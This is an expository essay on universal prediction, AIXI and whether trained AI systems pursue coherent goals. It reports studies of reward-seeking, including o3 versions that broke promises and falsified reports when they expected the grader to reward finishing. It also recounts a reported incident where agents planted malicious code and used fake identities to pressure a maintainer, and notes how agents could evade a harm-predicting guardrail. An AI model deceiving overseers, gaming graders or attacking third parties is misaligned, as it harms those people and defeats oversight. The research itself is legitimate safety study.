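With Solomonoff's prior, the penalty grows in proportion to η × 2^K(μ), and Li and Teng prove that it reaches this order for infinitely many computable processes. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a process doubles the possible error. The exact predictor's error limit grows only in proportion to K(μ), so the convergence theorem's bound no longer holds with even a tiny approximation error. The choice of universal machine also matters more. If two machines differ by up to c bits in the program lengths they assign, a predictor that approximates one machine's prior may have an average error of order 4^c × η on tasks drawn from the other's prior.

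These are worst cases, and Li and Teng don't claim that training concentrates its errors this way. They offer the contrast as a partial explanation of why models can score well on benchmarks and still fail in unusual situations. They propose giving an important task family a larger share of the training data. If the rare task in the example made up 1% of the data, with η unchanged, η/w would fall from 10,000 to 1. By the same reasoning, mixing some of the original data into later training on a new task protects the old tasks. However, at a fixed level of accuracy, a better guarantee for one group means a weaker one for the other.

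Agents face a second kind of rarity, because their actions determine which situations they meet. Suwandi proves that the two kinds can multiply. If an agent takes an action 100 times more often than it appears in the training data, the penalty on a rare task can be of order 100 × η/w. This happens only if the agent has seen evidence of the rare task before making the prediction. Until then, the network makes the same predictions as it does for common tasks, and the penalty is only of order 100 × η. Considering only computable predictors does not remove the problem.

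For an agent's total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, Suwandi gives a more forgiving limit. The model's estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most

δ + √(0.35 × c × η)

where δ is the probability that the policy leads into a situation more than c times rarer in the training data than under the policy itself. With η = 0.0001, c = 100 and δ = 0.02, the error is at most 0.08. As δ approaches 1 the limit says nothing, and a planner may favour just such policies, as it did the series of choices that its model overrated.

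A model that imitates recorded behaviour can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own actions. Suppose an expert knows which of two doors hides a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the prize is behind whichever door is opened. If the model then opens a door at random and treats its choice as more recorded data, it will be almost certain that the prize is there, but it will be right only half the time. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. AIXI avoids it by taking its own actions as given. A network could learn to do the same by acting during training and observing the results.

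### AlexNot's search for short programs

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe AlexNot, a system they built without a neural network. It does explicitly what trained networks may be doing implicitly. It searches for programs that give the shortest description of its data by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates, and it keeps a weighted collection of possible answers as a rough Bayesian posterior.

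Case and Danger tested AlexNot on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle gives two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so a solver can't memorise them. AlexNot got 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The top three entries in the 2025 contest scored about the same on a different set of puzzles, but cost more than 5,000 times as much. Combined with the neural system that won that contest, AlexNot reached 31.53%, which Case and Danger say is better than either alone.

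The strongest neural models have since moved far ahead. "ARC-AGI-2" (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". AlexNot shows that explicit compression can solve some new problems from a handful of examples with almost no computation, but it is far from showing that this is the best way to solve them.

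AlexNot also succeeds partly because of the prior its builders chose. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide its search towards the ideas the puzzles are based on, such as movement and counting. This matches Solomonoff's suggestion to put existing knowledge into the reference machine. A language model instead gets its starting assumptions from an enormous amount of training, and its much higher score doesn't show whether it then weighs hypotheses by simplicity, familiarity or something else.

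### Google DeepMind's view of pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model is trained to predict text. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* treats pretraining on internet text as a bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. This is one of its arguments that the current approach to AI could go far beyond human ability without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, though it calls the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

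Good evidence supports the first half of the view. Predicting text from many sources pushes a network towards the mixture of those sources, and Chinchilla's results on images and speech show that the mixture can be useful well beyond text. Calling the prior "universal" is harder to justify. A language model's prior reflects what people write, which may be an advantage for human purposes, as Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, but is quite different from weighting every program by its length. We can always choose a universal machine whose short programs print internet text. But as Sterkenburg objected, we can do the same for any computable predictor, so this choice is no evidence of how well language models will do on a new problem.

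The claim that networks improve with scale is also about average performance. Genewein and colleagues divide a network's loss into three parts: the randomness in the data, the extra loss of the exact universal predictor, and the remaining gap between that predictor and the network. They expect the gap to shrink as networks grow. But by Li and Teng's theorem, a gap that is small on average can still be enormous for one rare process. A very capable system will often work on such problems.

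According to the DeepMind report, AIXI should be compared with a network design together with its training procedure, because AIXI is a method of learning. A finished language model should be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same training data. Even then, they differ greatly in a way the report lists among the limitations of current systems. Solomonoff's predictor keeps learning from everything it has ever observed, while a language model with fixed parameters can use only what fits in its context, unless someone retrains it or it can store notes and read them back.

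## Do trained AI systems maximise expected utility? Evidence from 2023 to 2026

A trained network could predict like a Bayesian without choosing like an expected-utility maximiser. Shah's construction supplies a utility function for any behaviour, so the question is meaningful only for a compact function, one that researchers could fit to some of a system's choices and then use to predict others. Evidence for such a function would include choices that fit a single ranking, without cycles, and that shift by the right amount when the probabilities of the outcomes change. The same values should also explain what the system does in different situations, including when nobody is asking about its preferences.

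### Programs that search for value and programs that do not

Some programs are built to maximise an explicit score. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, learned chess, Go, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules. For each position it simulates, its network estimates the immediate reward, the total reward likely to follow and which moves are worth considering. The program feeds these estimates into a tree search much like the one in MC-AIXI-CTW, and usually plays the move that the search rates highest. It is therefore a rough expected-utility maximiser for the score of the game it is playing, and it has no values about anything else.

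A language-model agent has no separate component that calculates expected utility. Its network assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and ordinary software picks one. When the text contains a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the context. During training, reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable if they led to high rewards. After training, the agent receives no reward. It may write out a comparison of its options before acting, or the network may do something equivalent internally, but only experiments can show whether the network does this.

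### Fitting a utility function to a language model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. Each question asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. Because answers can depend on how a question is presented, the team asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

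They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average. The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose x in 84% of its answers.

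With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, but the fit uses only 1,000 parameters, so a good fit is informative in a way that Shah's function is not. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately, and those models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. Random answers would make a quarter of all triples of outcomes cyclic, but for the largest models fewer than 1% were.

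Avoiding cyclic preferences is the easier part of the theory to satisfy. As the umbrella example showed, a utility function must also represent how much better one outcome is than another. The Thurstonian fit infers these differences in utility from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, but they may not predict its choices between gambles. If the fit places three outcomes at 0, 1 and 2, for example, an expected-utility maximiser with those utilities would be indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two.

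Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including lotteries among the options and comparing the utility fitted to each lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, even for lotteries whose probabilities were not stated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. This is stronger evidence than the absence of cycles, since a model could rank all 500 outcomes consistently and still give lotteries utilities far from these averages.

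The team also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility in their fitted function in just over 60% of cases, so the function predicts answers to open questions to some extent but is often wrong.

GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later count against consistent maximisation over time. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out, described GPT-4o's choices well, while the exponential discounting used in most versions of AIXI described them poorly. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it can also make an agent reverse its plans. For example, if money that arrives in n months is worth 1/(1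 + 0.1n) of its face value, an agent will prefer $1,500 in 18 months to $1,000 in 12 months, but a year later it will prefer the $1,000 immediately to the $1,500 in six months.

| Payment | Value when it is due now or next month | Value when it is due in 24 or 25 months |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, sooner | 1,000 | 294 |
| $1,080, a month later | 982 | 309 |

Two years in advance, the agent prefers to wait for the larger payment. If it reapplies the same discount curve from the current date each month, it will prefer the smaller payment by the time that one is due, and someone could charge it a penny each time it switches.

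A model's answers can split evenly between two options even if it isn't indifferent between them. If it always answered A, for example, averaging over both orders of the options would produce an even split. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are more complete, but some of it may only mean that the order of the options affects them less. The questions also require a choice where a model may have no preference. Adding a dollar to one option in an evenly split pair, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album, could show whether the model was indifferent or had a preferential gap.

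A model may give consistent answers without pursuing a goal. The fitted utilities of different models became more alike with scale, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because their training text overlaps. If so, the utilities may partly summarise what that text treats as good or bad. The team also found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

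They obtained such exchange rates by fitting utilities of the form a × ln(N) + b to N lives saved. Under this curve, taken literally, saving ten people for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of saving one or a hundred. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator would take the gamble, which saves 50.5 people on average. A model with these stated values might never have made a decision about anyone's life, and whether it would act on them is an open question.

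### Why a general agent must contain a model of its world

Ramsey showed how to calculate a person's beliefs from their choices among gambles. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an AI agent can carry out many different instructions, a model of its environment can similarly be calculated from its choices, even if its designers never built one in.

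The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A goal is a series of sub-goals to be reached in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, someone might tell a maintenance robot either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

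Under these conditions, an observer who knows only which action the agent takes for each goal and history can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 1/2 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals with a depth of 51, and at most 0.0105 for a depth of 5,001. At a depth of 5,001, even an agent with a δ of 0.9 would reveal P to within about 0.03.

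The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible tasks. Suppose each press of a button opens a door with probability 0.3. Before pressing it ten times, the agent must commit either to the door opening at most r times or to it opening more than r times. If r is 3, the first task succeeds 65% of the time, so a competent agent chooses it. If r is 2, the first task succeeds only 38% of the time, so the agent chooses the second. The value of r at which the agent switches shows roughly what probability it assigns to the door opening on each press, and using more presses gives a more precise estimate.

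In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that were much less competent than the theorem assumes. The models' errors shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that see only part of their environment.

The result does not cover agents that care only about the next step. To open a door in one step, an agent needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices in such tasks reveal no useful limit on the probabilities. A general agent can also be ignorant of very rare transitions. The theorem is about the information in an agent's policy. An enormous table of correct actions would contain the same information, so the theorem leaves open whether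 the agent consults anything like a model when it acts.

This supports only the world-model half of the idealised agent. In the theorem, the agent is given its goal from outside, like an instruction, and could pursue one goal today and its opposite tomorrow with the same model of the world. Inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour normally requires already knowing its model. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent wants anything in particular, or that it satisfies the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage, which they say current agents do not satisfy.

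### Separating what the user wants from what the grader rewards

In Cohen's argument about the magic box, two hypotheses about the source of reward fit all of the agent's training equally well. Someone observing a trained language model faces a related problem. A model that writes good code may be aiming at what the user wants, or at what would be rewarded by the automatic grader that scored its work during training.

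Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these possibilities by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewarded one style of Python code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. The documents described these preferences but not how AI systems responded to them, so the models had no example to imitate.

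The "grader gap" is how often one copy uses a given style when the grader wants it, minus how often the other copy uses it when the users want it. If those rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the copies side with the grader. The documents need to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences because, in early trials with only one party's preference in the documents, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing.

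To check the method, the team trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests the gaps pointed to the party the model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

The main experiment used four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Conflicts between other parties, such as users and European law, had much less effect on the change between versions.

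Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
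|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and a second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The documents that favoured finishing the task barely changed the late version's behaviour, which suggests that this version may already have assumed graders reward finished tasks. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership disapproved of broken promises, reasoned that the grader would only run unit tests, and broke its promise.

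This is the closest evidence so far to the structure of expected utility in an agent's actions. The late version's honesty depended on its belief about what would be rewarded, as the walker's choice about the umbrella depended on the forecast. We would expect this if reward were its fixed goal. But the experiment doesn't show that a single goal governs everything the model does. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and their method doesn't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or wants it for some further purpose.

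The released o3 also had training that these versions lacked. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that reward-seeking and cheating do not imply each other. A model may have a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without considering its grader, while a reward-seeker may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well. Still, training a model to cheat can make it more sensitive to graders in general. Such training raised the average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

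### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* pointed out that a policy can earn high reward without representing reward. Training may be more likely to favour a policy that does represent reward when the tasks are more varied. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, and each strategy is reinforced whenever it helps. A habit that helps with only one kind of task is reinforced about 100 times if there are ten kinds, but only about once if there are 1,000. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 rounds in either case.

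*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very improbable at the start, provided that training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in the starting probability, the variety required grows by roughly the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments when the amount of computation is fixed. The team checked the framework on several models and training methods. This provides a better basis for predicting trained goals than the coherence theorems, which don't describe how training works.

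However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the contrastive experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a small course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in the ways that matter, but the result makes it risky to generalise from one company's training run.

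Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like the pursuit of good scores. This is also a fair description of the experiments, which show some pressure towards a common goal and a good deal of behaviour that this pressure does not explain.

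### When a model's judgement and its actions differ

Preference tests assume that what a model says about an outcome predicts what it will do. An incident in July 2026 gave reason to doubt this. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The agents had open internet access, and the institute had switched off some of their safety filters. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it.

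In October, AISI published a follow-up study of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not reduce how often it attacked. When they asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said the attack would be harmful.

This does not prove that the model lacks a utility function. An agent that assigned −10 to the harm and +20 to completing its task would truthfully call the attack harmful and carry it out anyway. The difference could also arise because the agent doubted what it was told and thought the scenario was artificial. A sharper test would be to ask the model which action it would choose, all things considered, and then put it in that situation. If its answer and its action still differed, a single utility function over the described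 outcomes could not explain both, unless the model's beliefs had changed in between.

A developer could have asked the model about such attacks, received reassuring answers and drawn the wrong conclusion about what it would do. *Utility Engineering* fits its utilities to answers to similar questions, so they may describe how a model answers questionnaires better than how it acts when it has a task to finish.

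### A predictor without goals

One response to the risk that training gives agents goals nobody chose is to build the Bayesian learner without the utility maximiser. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The aim is something close to a Bayesian mixture of theories.

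Such a mixture protects against overconfidence. Suppose two theories of a new drug are equally probable given the data, and one gives a 98% chance that the drug is safe while the other gives 40%. A system that picked one theory might give 98%, while the mixture gives 69%. An ideal predictor also would not be rewarded for telling people what they wanted to hear, unlike a language model trained to please a grader.

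A good predictor needs little added to it to become an agent. A short program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve some goal, then carry out the action with the highest probability. This is the decision rule of expected utility. Conversely, the theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that a general agent contains a predictor. Together, the two arguments suggest that there is little difference between a good predictor and an agent. The program would be dangerous even if the predictor had no goals, since the programmer would supply one.

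Bengio and colleagues propose using the same ability as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate were too high. Suppose the limit is one in a thousand. If theories with 99% of the weight imply that an action is harmless, and the rest imply a 50% chance of serious harm, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.5, or five in a thousand, so the system would block the action. A system that used only the most probable theory would allow it.

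This answers the charge that a predictor without goals would be useless well, but it only partly answers the objection. A guardrail restrains only the agents that someone connects to it, and preventing people from building their own agents by running the predictor in a loop requires control over who can use it. The guardrail also has to be accurate about the actions that agents propose. An agent that searches for a plan the guardrail will approve may find one whose danger the predictor underestimates.

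A predictor can also influence the world through its answers. If customers read that their bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that rewards accuracy on published forecasts could therefore favour forecasts that make themselves come true, which would give the system something like a goal. Training only on data that the system's answers could not have affected removes this incentive. Asking what would happen if nobody ever read the forecast also removes it, but the customers want to know what will happen to the bank after they read the forecast.
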